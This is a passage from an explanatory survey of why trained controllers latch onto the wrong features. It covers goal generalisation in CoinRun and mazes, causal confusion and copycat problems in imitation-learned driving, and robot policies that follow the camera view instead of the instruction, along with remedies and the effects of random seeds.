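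Armstrong and colleagues tried another approach for cases where no training level separates the coin from the right-hand side, but images from new levels that do are available. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, compared images from 50 new CoinRun levels with training images and constructed two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side. After a person chose between them, an agent trained on the chosen function collected 71.70% of randomly placed coins. Without the person's choice, an agent that pursued both goals collected 65.42%. Both results improve on 59.13%, but the better agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

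### Larger maze studies and earlier goals

In the most extensive recent study of this kind, shape generally influenced agents more than color did, reversing the original result about color. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in mazes to reach one of 12 objects, which combined three colors with four shapes. They then tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects, including colors and shapes that had never been goals. The cross shape had the strongest effect and the color black the weakest.

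The study differs from the earlier ones in its network, image size, maze design and colors, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. Still, the reversal makes it seem unlikely that maze agents generally prefer color.

Brown and Young also found that an agent's choices depended on its earlier training. Of the 108 agents in their main analysis, 96 learned to reach one object and then trained on another goal. Features of the first goal often still attracted these agents, even when those features no longer earned a reward.

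To explain this, the researchers built a simple model in which an object's value to the agent is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed target. If the target is 1 and all features start at zero and are equally easy to learn, training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 0.5 each. If the goal then changes to a black cross, cross provides half of the target, so black and cross gain 0.25 each. The final values are 0.5 for red, 0.75 for cross and 0.25 for black.

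Red keeps its value because it never appears in the second stage. Black ends up with half the value it would have had from training only on the black cross, because the cross shape already had some value from the first stage. Brown and Young observed both patterns in their agents. The calculation is the same as in the linear controller, except that training on the second goal starts from the weights learned on the first.

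Their full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others. It predicted the choices of agents trained on two goals even when they fitted it only to agents trained on one. This suggests that some choices that training leaves open are predictable from an agent's history. A version of the model that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well.

However, the study can't show how much of the remaining variation comes from the seed, because Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals and training conditions. They also used only one network design, learning algorithm and type of game, and caution that the advantage of shape over color probably reflects the network's design.

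Ramanauskas and Şimşek also caution that the exact mechanism may be limited to simple games, because real objects rarely have pure colors that appear in only one or two channels. They add that their maze may have been too uniform for the agents to learn anything general about color or shape. They expect more complex agents that learn from images to show real preferences between the two.

The broader problem is more likely to carry over, because cameras and other sensors also provide the same information in several forms. But nobody can afford to train hundreds of copies of a leading AI model to find out how often the seed changes its behavior. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore advise caution in explaining why a particular model behaves as it does, since an explanation that is correct for one trained copy may be wrong for another.

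## Imitation-trained drivers that brake when the brake light is on

The maze agents' features stopped coinciding only because researchers placed new objects in the mazes. A controller trained to drive by imitation can face the same kind of conflict between features without anyone arranging it, because its actions change what it observes.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. A network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. Each image shows the road through the windshield and the dashboard below it, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. A second, identical network learns from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both match the recorded actions closely, but on the road only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake only when the light is already on.

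This example is an illustration rather than an experiment, but simple arithmetic shows why it is plausible. Suppose the network makes ten decisions a second, the light in each image reflects the previous decision, and in a one-minute recording the driver brakes once, for five seconds, to let a pedestrian cross. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on is then wrong twice in 600 decisions, once when the driver starts to brake and once when the driver releases the brake. A network that brakes for the pedestrian but misjudges 1% of the images makes six mistakes, so it scores worse on the recording. On the road, the first network starts with the light off, so it doesn't brake, which keeps the light off, and it never brakes.

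### Why more input can make a learner worse

In a causal diagram, arrows lead from causes to effects. A simple one for this example has two branches:

- earlier road and braking → road ahead now → braking now
- earlier road and braking → brake light now

The brake light and the driver's braking are correlated because both depend on what happened a moment earlier, not because the light causes the braking. A driver who was braking for a pedestrian a tenth of a second ago is usually still braking for them. This correlation also holds in new recordings of the same driver. As de Haan and colleagues pointed out in a 2018 workshop version of the paper, this makes the failure different from ordinary overfitting, because an overfitted model already fails on new examples of the same kind.

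The correlation between the brake light and the expert's braking no longer holds once the network is driving, because the light then depends on the network's own braking. A pedestrian, however, is as good a reason to brake as before. Masking the dashboard helps because the network can then predict braking only from the road.

In the earlier cases, a controller could rely on the wrong feature without harm until its surroundings changed. Here the features are interchangeable only on recorded data, so the training method matters more than it did for the wheeled robot. If that robot had a brake light and learned by trial and error, braking only when the light was on would make it hit the first box and lose points. Reinforcement learning would therefore remove this ambiguity, but not the one between apparent size and rate of expansion.

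### Adding the previous action to the input

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Hopper is a one-legged robot, and the other three tasks are the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. An expert trained by reinforcement learning supplied the demonstrations. The researchers trained identical networks to imitate the expert, with and without information about its previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, they gave the previous action as one or more extra input numbers, which they replaced with random noise for the comparison networks. In the Atari games, they displayed the previous action as a small white digit in a corner of the screen.

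All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. When they were put in control, those without the extra information approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew. Those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did, although de Haan and colleagues used up to 300,000 training samples in Hopper and 800,000 in Pong. In the workshop version, a network trained to control a two-legged robot with the previous action in its input didn't improve with more data.

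In Pong, the networks given the digit as input had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but played worse. The digit helped to predict the recorded actions, so training did not choose arbitrarily between two equally good features. The case is therefore partly a mismatch between the training objective and the task, rather than pure underspecification. Training more seeds and keeping the one with the lowest held-out error would not fix the problem.

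Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, measured the effect in 15 Atari games, using human players as the experts. They trained eight networks per game and tested each one 100 times. Showing the previous action on the screen lowered the average score in all 15 games, with a median drop of 26%, ranging from 1% in Freeway to 64% in Demon Attack. Most of these networks probably still responded to the game as well as to the marker, because a network that only repeated its last action would probably do far worse.

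The effect also appears without an artificial marker. De Haan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Wang and colleagues, in which networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Networks that received the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than those that didn't, but they drove about half as far, needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3 and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The difference in collisions is less certain because the number varied widely within each group.

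### Searching for the right set of causes

Engineers can mask a dashboard light if they know it is the problem. De Haan and colleagues wanted a method that would find the misleading input automatically.

Statistics from the recordings were not enough to identify the causes of the expert's action. In MountainCar, the true causes are the car's position and speed, which carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the action. The previous action carried 0.65 bits, so it looked as relevant as they did. A standard test for causes checks whether a variable still adds information once the previous situation and action are known. Here the test would have found no causes, because all three variables added less than 0.03 bits. The car's position and speed added so little because they follow exactly from their earlier values.

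Their method therefore tries out different sets of causes:

1. Train one network on inputs from which the program deletes a random selection of variables each time, and tell the network which ones are missing. The result works as a separate controller for every possible set of causes.
2. Choose a set, let its controller perform the task once and record the total reward.
3. Use linear regression on the results so far to estimate how much each variable adds to the reward or takes away from it.
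4. Choose the next set at random, favoring variables with high estimates, and repeat. At the end, keep the most probable set.

With a road variable and a light variable, there are four possible sets of inputs. Controllers that receive the light would tend to get less reward, so the estimate for the light would fall and the method would select only the road. For the Atari images, another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Thirty variables allow over a billion sets, but the regression estimates only one weight per variable.

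A second version asks the expert instead of measuring reward. The program collects situations in which the controllers for different sets disagree most, which are in effect conflict tests. It then asks the expert what to do in them and favors the sets whose controllers agree with the answers.

The version that uses rewards worked better. In MountainCar and Hopper, it identified the true causes and came close to the performance of networks without the extra input after tens of trials. In Pong, it dropped the white digit as irrelevant and kept the ball and paddles. The version that queries the expert recovered only part of the lost performance in MountainCar and Hopper, and didn't work on the Atari games.

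The method depends on having input variables that are each either a cause of the expert's actions or not. Performance fell when de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three variables so that each input number combined all three. The trials also require letting bad controllers act, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road.

### DAgger: expert labels where the learner goes

An older remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), doesn't look for causes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger first trains a controller on ordinary demonstrations. The controller then acts, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action. DAgger adds these labeled situations to the earlier data, trains a new controller on everything and repeats the process.

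DAgger was designed to address a general weakness of imitation. One mistake can take a controller into situations the expert never encountered, where it makes more mistakes. If a controller errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. With DAgger, this excess can grow roughly in proportion to Tε, provided that the expert could recover quickly from the controller's mistakes and some controller can match the expert with error ε on all the collected data. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a drive of a thousand steps, the first bound is 1,000, which allows a mistake at every step, while the second is about one, plus a constant.

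DAgger also solves the brake-light problem. The first controller approaches a pedestrian without braking, and the expert labels the resulting images "brake" although the light is off. Recordings of the expert would contain few such images. In the terms used for the linear controller, DAgger adds separation, even if nobody suspects the light.

DAgger's drawback is the number of expert labels it needs. De Haan and colleagues found that it needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to match networks without the extra input. Their own method needs fewer because it only chooses among controllers it has already trained, whereas DAgger has to train the correct behavior using the new labels.

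That advantage disappeared in a harder comparison by Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), who tested both methods on simulated robots without adding an explicit marker in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. On the four robots where the search for causes could run, it did no better than plain imitation. On one of them, a two-legged robot, the search scored 474 and plain imitation scored 592. DAgger scored 701 with 100 expert answers and 2,170 with 1,000, close to the expert's 2,428. Wen and colleagues attribute the search's failure to its need for cleanly separated variables.

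### Copying past actions without a brake light

Wen and colleagues gave their robots only the positions of their joints. A robot must compare its positions at two successive moments to work out its speed, but this comparison also reveals its last action. Wen and colleagues call the resulting tendency to repeat that action the *copycat problem*. In their driving example, a car waits at a red light and starts when the light turns green. A controller that always repeats the previous action is wrong only at the moment the recorded car starts, but on the road it never starts moving.

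For all six robots, the imitators' next actions were easier to predict from their past actions than the expert's were. Some imitators of a running robot never began to move. Adding input from a second moment still improved performance for five of the six robots, but by much less than it could have.

Wen and colleagues then trained the controller against a second network, which was trained to recover the previous action from the controller's internal activity. The controller learned to remove information about the previous action, except where it helped predict the next one. With an added limit on how much information the controller could pass on, the average score on Hopper rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. Without that limit, the controller scored 683. Its error on held-out demonstrations was more than ten times that of plain imitation, so choosing between those two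 by that error would have selected the worse controller. The method did not significantly improve performance on tasks with images.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) attributes such failures to a shift between the inputs a controller is trained on and those it later encounters, rather than to mistaken causes. The controller's own decisions affect its later inputs, which makes the shift worse. The paper argues that for many problems a simulator can be used to correct the shift without querying the expert again. It also argues that the usual test tasks are too simple to show how badly errors can build up.

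For a dashboard light, the two explanations lead to much the same controller. They differ when a variable is both a real cause of the driver's actions and a clue to what the driver was just doing, which the controller can copy. A car's own speed is one such variable. A driver needs it to brake correctly, so removing it from the set of causes would be a mistake. Spencer and colleagues' account seems to fit that case better.

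### Driving scores that depend on the seed

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem with speed as the input feature. The researchers trained controllers on up to 100 hours of driving by an automated expert in the simulator CARLA, using a camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction as input. In the recordings, a car that is standing still, for instance at a red light, almost always stays still at the next moment. Some controllers learned to rely on this correlation, so they stopped and failed to start again, which the researchers call the inertia problem. It became more common with more training data, and on most tests the best controllers had trained on only 10 hours.

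To reduce this problem, they also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. The extra task doesn't separate speed from the road, so the network can still learn the wrong solution. It may help by making the visual signs of when to drive easier for the controller to use.

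They then trained the same controller twelve times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The table gives their estimate of how much the success rate varied.

| Traffic | Random starting weights | Image network pretrained on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 23% | 4% |
| Regular | 26% | 12% |
| Dense | 42% | 38% |

Pretraining gives every run the same starting weights for most of the network. This removed most of the variation between runs on empty streets but little of it in dense traffic, where the order of the training data may matter more.

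Codevilla and colleagues compared two of the pretrained controllers in detail. One often ran into other cars, while the other had fewer collisions but tended to stop for no reason until time ran out. The stopping would fit a controller that relied more on its own speed, but they didn't test which features either controller used, and the first may just have been worse at noticing cars. They recommend training several copies and choosing the best one. Test drives can reveal differences that an error score on recordings would miss, because the controller's own actions separate features that occur together in the recordings.

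### Remedies that use gaze and other clues

*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes causal confusion as a persistent challenge for driving systems. One of the simplest remedies it lists is to randomly hide the car's past motion during training, an approach taken from the driving system ChauffeurNet. De Haan and colleagues found that this kind of remedy helped in MountainCar and Hopper, but less than their search for causes. Wen and colleagues found that it did worse than plain imitation on five of their six robots.

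Newer methods try to learn better controllers from fixed recordings. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) addresses disturbances, such as wind, that affect both the recorded situation and the recorded action. If a disturbance fades after a known number of steps, events older than that can help predict the present situation but are unrelated to the present disturbance. The method predicts the situation and the action from those older events, then trains the controller on the predictions. It outperformed earlier causal methods on simulated robots.

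*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) applies this framework to the brake light by treating the hazard on the road as the disturbance. The fit seems awkward because the method is meant to remove the disturbance's influence on the controller, but a driver should respond to the hazard.

Another approach is to record where the expert looks as well as what the expert does. Gaze hints at why the driver brakes, since drivers watch the pedestrian and not the brake light. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tracked the gaze of people playing Atari games and driving in CARLA. They used the gaze data only during training, when they rewarded the network for being most active in the parts of the image where the person had looked, so the trained controller needs no eye tracker.

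This raised Atari scores over plain imitation by an average of 27% when the previous action was shown on the screen and 13% when it wasn't. The larger gain suggests that gaze reduces reliance on the marker. But it brought scores back to the level of plain imitation without the marker in only 4 of the 15 games. In CARLA, gaze improved driving scores by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. These results come from only one trained controller per method, so given how much scores varied between Codevilla and colleagues' seeds, part of this gain could be chance. The researchers also say that the gaze method isn't designed to stop copying over time. Even when the driver looks at the right car, the network can still work out the last action from how that car moved between images.

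*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) replaced the eye tracker with a vision-language model, which picks out the objects that matter for each recorded action. Training then penalizes the controller for activity elsewhere in the image. In CARLA, the average driving score rose from 47.8 to 62.4 on familiar routes and from 12.2 to 30.2 on new ones. These scores were about two points higher than those of the best method based on human gaze, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

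Gong and colleagues also drew the previous action on the images, using a red circle as the brake light. Their method still did better than the others, but its score fell to 44.7 on familiar routes and 26.8 on new ones. The drop on new routes could be chance, but the drop of almost 18 points on familiar routes is too large to be chance, so the controller had probably not learned to ignore the light.

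## Robot arms that follow the camera view instead of the instruction

A *generalist robot policy* learns many tasks and must determine from its input which one to perform. It receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Most recent ones are vision-language-action models. To build one, researchers take a network already trained on images and text and train it further to imitate recorded robot movements. The instruction should determine the task, but in the recordings the images are often enough to identify it, so a policy can match the recorded movements without using the instruction.

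In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies in a simulator to do a task with a spoon. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The policies had been trained on Open X-Embodiment, which combines over a million robot recordings from many projects. The spoon task came from one project and the can task from another, so something in the scene had apparently outweighed the instruction.

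Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a policy already trained on large robot datasets, to control a real arm, using two sets of 20 demonstrations. In one set, a camera on the left filmed the arm putting a bag of tissues on a plate. In the other, a camera on the right filmed it putting a bag of snacks on the plate. Both bags were always on the table, so only the instruction and the camera view indicated which to pick up.

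In the conflict test, the researchers swapped the cameras. An observer scored each trial 1 if the arm clearly performed the task previously paired with that camera, 0 if it attempted the requested task, and 0.5 if its behavior was unclear. The average score was 0.6, and the arm completed the requested task in 20% of trials.

Ordinary tests can miss this problem because they repeat the pairings of camera view and instruction from training. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy trained without any instructions that succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy trained with instructions. The second policy may have used its instructions, but this test can hardly show that it did, because they added only about three percentage points.

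### Why the view reveals the task

A project in Open X-Embodiment typically used a few scenes and camera positions and a short list of tasks. Xing and colleagues analyzed 27 of its collections and found that most had fewer than ten distinct tasks. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one collection. A network that recognizes a laboratory's table or camera angle can therefore rule out most tasks before using the instruction.

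Xing and colleagues express the strength of this link as a formula. Let u be the task and v the camera view. Suppose that two equally large collections have no tasks or views in common, and that within each collection the view says nothing about the task. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, so a choice among n equally likely options has an entropy of log₂ n. Mutual information, written I(u, v), is the number of bits that one variable reveals about the other. Dividing it by the average of the two entropies gives a score from 0, when the variables are independent, to 1, when each determines the other:

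normalized mutual information = 2 × I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

Identifying a task in the pooled data takes one bit to determine the collection, plus the average entropy of the tasks within a collection. The same is true of views, so

H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2 and H(v) = 1 + (H(v₁) + H(v₂))/2,

where the subscripts refer to the two collections. Because no view occurs in both collections, seeing the view reveals the collection, which is one bit. It reveals nothing more about the task, so I(u, v) = 1. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the collections, then H(u) + H(v) = 2 + C/2, and

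normalized mutual information = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4).

The table applies this to collections in which all tasks and views are equally common.

| Each collection contains | C, in bits | Normalized mutual information | How often the view alone identifies the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 view | 0 | 1 | Always |
| 2 tasks, 2 views | 4 | 0.5 | Half the time |
| 8 tasks, 8 views | 12 | 0.25 | One time in eight |

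When C is 0, as with the two bags, the view and the instruction are equally sufficient. When C is 12, a policy that ignored the instruction would usually attempt the wrong task, so training strongly favors using the instruction. The view reveals one bit in every case, but the score falls because it takes more information to specify each task and view. A score of 0.25 therefore doesn't mean that a policy follows the camera a quarter of the time.

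*APT* (2026) gives a short proof that if the image leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the instruction, the best policy that uses only images has a training loss at most ε higher than the best policy that uses both. For the three rows of the table, ε is 0, 1 and 3 bits. *APT* argues that when ε is small, training tends toward the image-only policy because that policy is simpler. The proof shows only that ignoring the instruction raises the loss very little in that case.

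The formula's score can also fall when the view still identifies the task, because C counts variety in views as well as in tasks. If each collection contained one task filmed from eight views, C would be 6 and the score would fall to 0.4. The extra views can make the camera rule harder to learn, but each view would still identify the task, so a policy could fit all the recordings without the instruction.

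Overlap between collections can make it wrong. For each collection, take the fraction of recordings with a shared task and the fraction with a shared view, and let K be the sum of these four fractions. Xing and colleagues give the bound

normalized mutual information ≤ (4 − K) / (C + 4 − K),

which reaches zero when the collections overlap completely. The bound holds if each shared task and view is equally common in both collections, but the paper omits this condition, and without it the bound can fail. Suppose both collections contain the same two tasks and the same two views, but the first task and the first view each make up 90% of one collection and 10% of the other. The overlap is complete, yet the view still predicts the task correctly 82% of the time. Collections therefore need to share tasks and views in similar proportions.

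### More views, closer views and more tasks

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm had to put a bowl on a red plate, and the tasks differed in where the bowl started, such as in a drawer or on a shelf. The instruction named the starting place. In training, the researchers always paired one group of starting places with one range of camera angles and a second group with another. In the test, they swapped the ranges.

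The experiments used three policies: π0, a smaller vision-language-action model called MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction and has to find the bowl in the image. When each training collection covered a narrow range of camera angles and the two ranges were far apart, all three policies failed every trial with exchanged views. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced reliance on the view, and with enough of either change, every policy succeeded in some trials. Success required more change than ending the reliance on the view did, so a policy could stop following the camera and still fail to place the bowl.

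Distance between the views probably matters for the same reason that a larger signal dominates the wheeled robot's linear controller. Because the researchers kept the centers of the ranges fixed, widening the ranges also brought their edges closer together, so the benefit of variety isn't fully separate from the benefit of closeness. They also chose ranges around the point where the policies' behavior changed, so the results show that these properties can matter, but not how much they matter in a typical dataset.

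Variety failed to help in two cases. One was Diffusion Policy, which received no instructions. Adding more starting places to each collection didn't reduce its reliance on the shortcut, though it did for the two policies that received instructions. Xing and colleagues suggest that without an instruction, Diffusion Policy couldn't identify which parts of the image were relevant.

In the other case, more variety reduced MiniVLA's success with exchanged views to zero. The researchers had increased the number of camera views from two to ten by giving each of ten tasks its own view. The formula gives a score of 0.46 for two views with five tasks each. With ten views, the score rises to 1 because the view identifies the task exactly. Some real datasets have the same flaw. In one from Berkeley, people moved around in the background over the course of the recording as the tasks changed, so the background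 became a clue to the task.

### A third object and artificial views

On the real arm, Xing and colleagues tried two ways of breaking the link between camera and bag. In one, they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras. In the other, they used an image generator to redraw every recorded image as if the other camera had taken it.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
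|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

If half of each camera's demonstrations showed the third object, the normalized mutual information would fall from 1 to 0.4. But the new data did not strictly rule out the shortcut, because a policy could still match every demonstration by checking whether the instruction mentioned the third object and otherwise following the camera. The policy didn't learn this rule, probably because once it had to use the instruction for one object, using it for all three was easier than combining two rules.

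The artificial views ruled out the shortcut because they showed each bag from both sides. They seemed to help less, perhaps because generated images contain errors, but with ten trials per condition, the difference between 55% and 75% could easily be chance.

A related method changes the objects instead of the view. In another test on the same arm, bananas always appeared with the left camera and a yellow tablecloth, and watermelons with the right camera and a bare table. A program cut the fruit out of each image, put the other fruit in its place and pasted the original elsewhere in the image as a distraction. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to about 0.25.

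### Different policies, same recordings

The dataset alone doesn't determine whether a policy follows the camera. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the LIBERO experiment with two tasks and a wider range of policies. They counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the bowl position that matched the camera than to the one in the instruction. When the views were far apart, π0 and its successor π0.5 took the shortcut in 99% and 100% of trials, while SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never took it.

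The researchers then replaced the part of SmolVLA that processes images and text. SmolVLA followed the camera view most with PaliGemma, the model inside π0. Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average score on general tests of vision and language, also often led to shortcuts. Starting with a more capable model therefore does not guarantee that a policy will use its instructions.

To see how the shortcut arises, the researchers blocked the action-generating part of each network from reading one kind of input at a time, layer by layer. In the early layers, image information moved the network's activity toward the task that matched the camera view. In SmolVLA, the instruction largely reversed this shift in later layers, but in policies that tended to take the shortcut, the correction was weak or absent.

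Their remedy, *task scrubbing*, attaches a small classifier to the network's image representation during training. The classifier learns to identify the task from the images, while the program adjusts the image-processing layers to increase its error. Meanwhile, the policy learns to imitate the recorded movements. Because the image representation keeps changing, the view becomes an unstable clue to the task, and the policy can more easily rely on the instruction, which doesn't change.

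The table shows results before and after scrubbing, averaged over three seeds. The last column gives success on the pairings of task and view that appeared in training.

| Policy | Took the shortcut | Success, views exchanged | Success, training pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
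| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 45% → 0% | 4% → 64% | 37% → 66% |
| SmolVLA with an untrained action module | 17% → 0% | 4% → 64% | 34% → 66% |

SmolVLA improved greatly even though it had never taken the shortcut. The unfamiliar pairing must have been disrupting its movements in some other way, so a low shortcut rate isn't enough to show that a policy is robust.

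Scrubbing changed which of two adequate rules was easier to learn. After training, a simple readout could still recover the task from the image representation, and each view still went with one task in every recording. A more direct approach, penalizing the network for attending to the image, worked for versions of SmolVLA, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of trials.

The method also worked for other visual cues. In one test on a physical two-armed robot, purple cups went to the left in training and green cups to the right, and a blue towel lay in the background whenever the cup was purple. The version of SmolVLA with the older vision-language model followed these cues in all 40 trials where they conflicted with the instruction. After scrubbing, it followed the instruction in all 40. Without the towel, when color was the only cue, the unscrubbed policy had followed color in just 17.5%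 of trials.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic because Gerigk and colleagues chose each policy's scrubbing strength based on its success in conflicting trials with one seed. They acknowledge that they have no reliable way to choose it from ordinary trials. Their method also requires a task label for each recording, and they tested it only on pairs of tasks. In a simulated test where the background color matched the task, scrubbing reduced π0.5's success on the training pairings from 97% to 57%.

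### Following the instruction to the wrong place

A policy that uses its instruction may still not look for the object the instruction names. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models for LIBERO tasks after swapping the positions of the requested object and another one. Five almost always reached for the requested object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but found the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

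This test can't show whether the scene or the instruction sent the arm to the old position, so Zhang and colleagues ran a second test in which they left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object. Three models, including SmolVLA, still moved the arm to where they had always moved it for the scene's original task. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, usually, π0.5 responded to the new instruction, but moved the arm to where the requested object had been in that object's own training scene. These models seemed to use the instruction to recall a location.

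SmolVLA ignored the camera angle in one study and followed the scene in the other. The two studies trained it on different data, but the results suggest that a model can ignore one visual cue and still follow another.

π0.5 had learned both to find a named object and to recall its usual place. In the network, image information linked to the object's name reached the action-generating part by one pathway, and the instruction also reached it directly by another. Zhang and colleagues blocked each pathway in turn, using a stricter count that credited the unaltered model with 29 successful reaches out of 200. Without the image pathway, it reached the moved object 0 times. Without the direct pathway, it did so 64 times.

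In the original scenes, the arm still reached successfully in 199 of 200 trials when the researchers blocked the direct pathway. The two pathways had agreed throughout training, so it was impossible to tell from training that one would override the other. Strengthening the first pathway and suppressing the second, without retraining, raised π0.5's success rate on tasks with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%.

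### What changes from one seed to another

Gerigk and colleagues' experiments with three random seeds give direct evidence that chance affects which feature a robot policy uses. SmolVLA with an untrained action module took the camera shortcut in 17% of trials on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Three percentages can have that average and spread only if one is close to 50 and the other two are close to zero, so one copy followed the camera about half the time, while two others trained on the same recordings hardly ever did.

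Every copy of π0 followed the camera, at an average rate of 99% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so engineers could not have chosen a better one. Scrubbing worked for two seeds of π0.5, but the third still took the shortcut in most trials.

Other robot studies show differences in behavior without identifying the feature responsible. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) reports 1,340 trials of four kinds of policy trained to put a green ball in a basket with an inexpensive arm. Four copies of SmolVLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations from different seeds, differed in how often they began to move. Once the arm had started, they succeeded in 1 of 2, 3 of 3, 4 of 6 and 7 of 10 trials, so there is no sign that they differed in how well they handled the ball.

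The demonstrations began with a pause of about 2.8 seconds before the operator moved, so a policy that stays still in the starting position imitates that pause correctly. This resembles the inertia problem in driving. When Cowling cut the pause from the data for another policy, Diffusion Policy, failures to start fell from 106 of 110 trials to 15 of 150. Cowling suggests that the seed affects how strongly each copy of SmolVLA learns the pause. This is plausible, but nobody trimmed SmolVLA's demonstrations or tested which inputs its copies relied on.

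Diffusion Policy's seeds also differed, but in how often they recovered after missing the ball. With 100 trimmed demonstrations, one copy succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and another in 0 of 20. Both usually missed the ball at first, but the better copy tried again and reached it in 7 of 10 trials, while the other did so in 2 of 20. Cowling found no clear differences between seeds for the other two kinds of policy.

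Small differences between copies are hard to detect on a real arm. When Cowling tested the same copy twice, its score changed by an average of two successes in ten. Cowling estimates that two copies tested ten times each must differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Many comparisons of robot policies use no more than ten trials each, so some of the differences they report between seeds may be due to chance.

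If controllers trained from different seeds do differ, engineers can choose among them. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers kept the peg-insertion controller that performed best with noise in its actions. They report that success under this noise correlated well with performance on the real robot, but give no figures. They then trained a camera-based policy to imitate controllers selected this way. On the real arm, it inserted the peg in 35 of 41 trials, though in only 9 of them at the first attempt.

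All the controllers received the objects' positions directly, and no test examined which of these inputs each one used. Their differences in strategy and success may therefore not involve features.

Adding noise to the actions can expose a strategy that depends on precise movement, such as dropping and catching the peg. It can't expose reliance on the wrong feature, because a copy of π0 that chooses its task from the camera view will choose the same task however accurately the arm moves. To reject such copies in favor of a better one, engineers would have to test each instruction with each camera view, and at least one of their copies would have to follow the instruction.

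## The argument that harder tasks leave fewer solutions

If every copy of a controller relies on the wrong feature, choosing among copies won't solve the problem. Engineers might instead make the training more demanding, in the hope that a robot arm that must do a thousand tasks in a hundred rooms has fewer ways to succeed than one that only moves two bags. According to the *contravariance principle*, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins named in 2024, the harder a task is, the fewer solutions a network of a given size has for it, and the more likely any two of those solutions are to resemble each other.

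The principle comes from research that compares artificial networks with brains. Networks trained to recognize images or sounds develop internal activity resembling brain recordings, even without being trained on those recordings. Networks that perform better tend to match the recordings more closely. If hard tasks have few solutions, evolution and training could arrive at similar ones independently.

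*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes a similar argument about AI models in general. Its *multitask scaling hypothesis* is that fewer internal representations are adequate for many tasks than for a few, so models should become more alike as they learn to do more. In a comparison of 78 image networks, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks represented images more similarly to one another than weaker networks did. This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because the comparison grouped networks by performance, not by the number of tasks they had trained on.

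### What the overlap of two sets proves

The reasoning behind both ideas is simple set theory. If S(A) is the set of controllers that solve task A, and S(B) is the set that solve task B, then a controller solves both tasks exactly when it belongs to both sets:

S(A and B) = S(A) ∩ S(B).

A controller that solves two tasks also solves each one alone, so adding a task never adds solutions. Scimeca and colleagues proved the same for adding training examples.

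However, B rules out no controllers if every controller that solves A also solves B, as when the braking robot also had to sound a horn. The overlap may also exclude the solution the engineers wanted. For example, they might have wanted the robot to use the infrared sensor, which the matt black boxes ruled out.

The argument also applies only when the longer list of tasks includes the shorter one. It doesn't show that ten easy tasks leave fewer solutions than one hard task that isn't among them.

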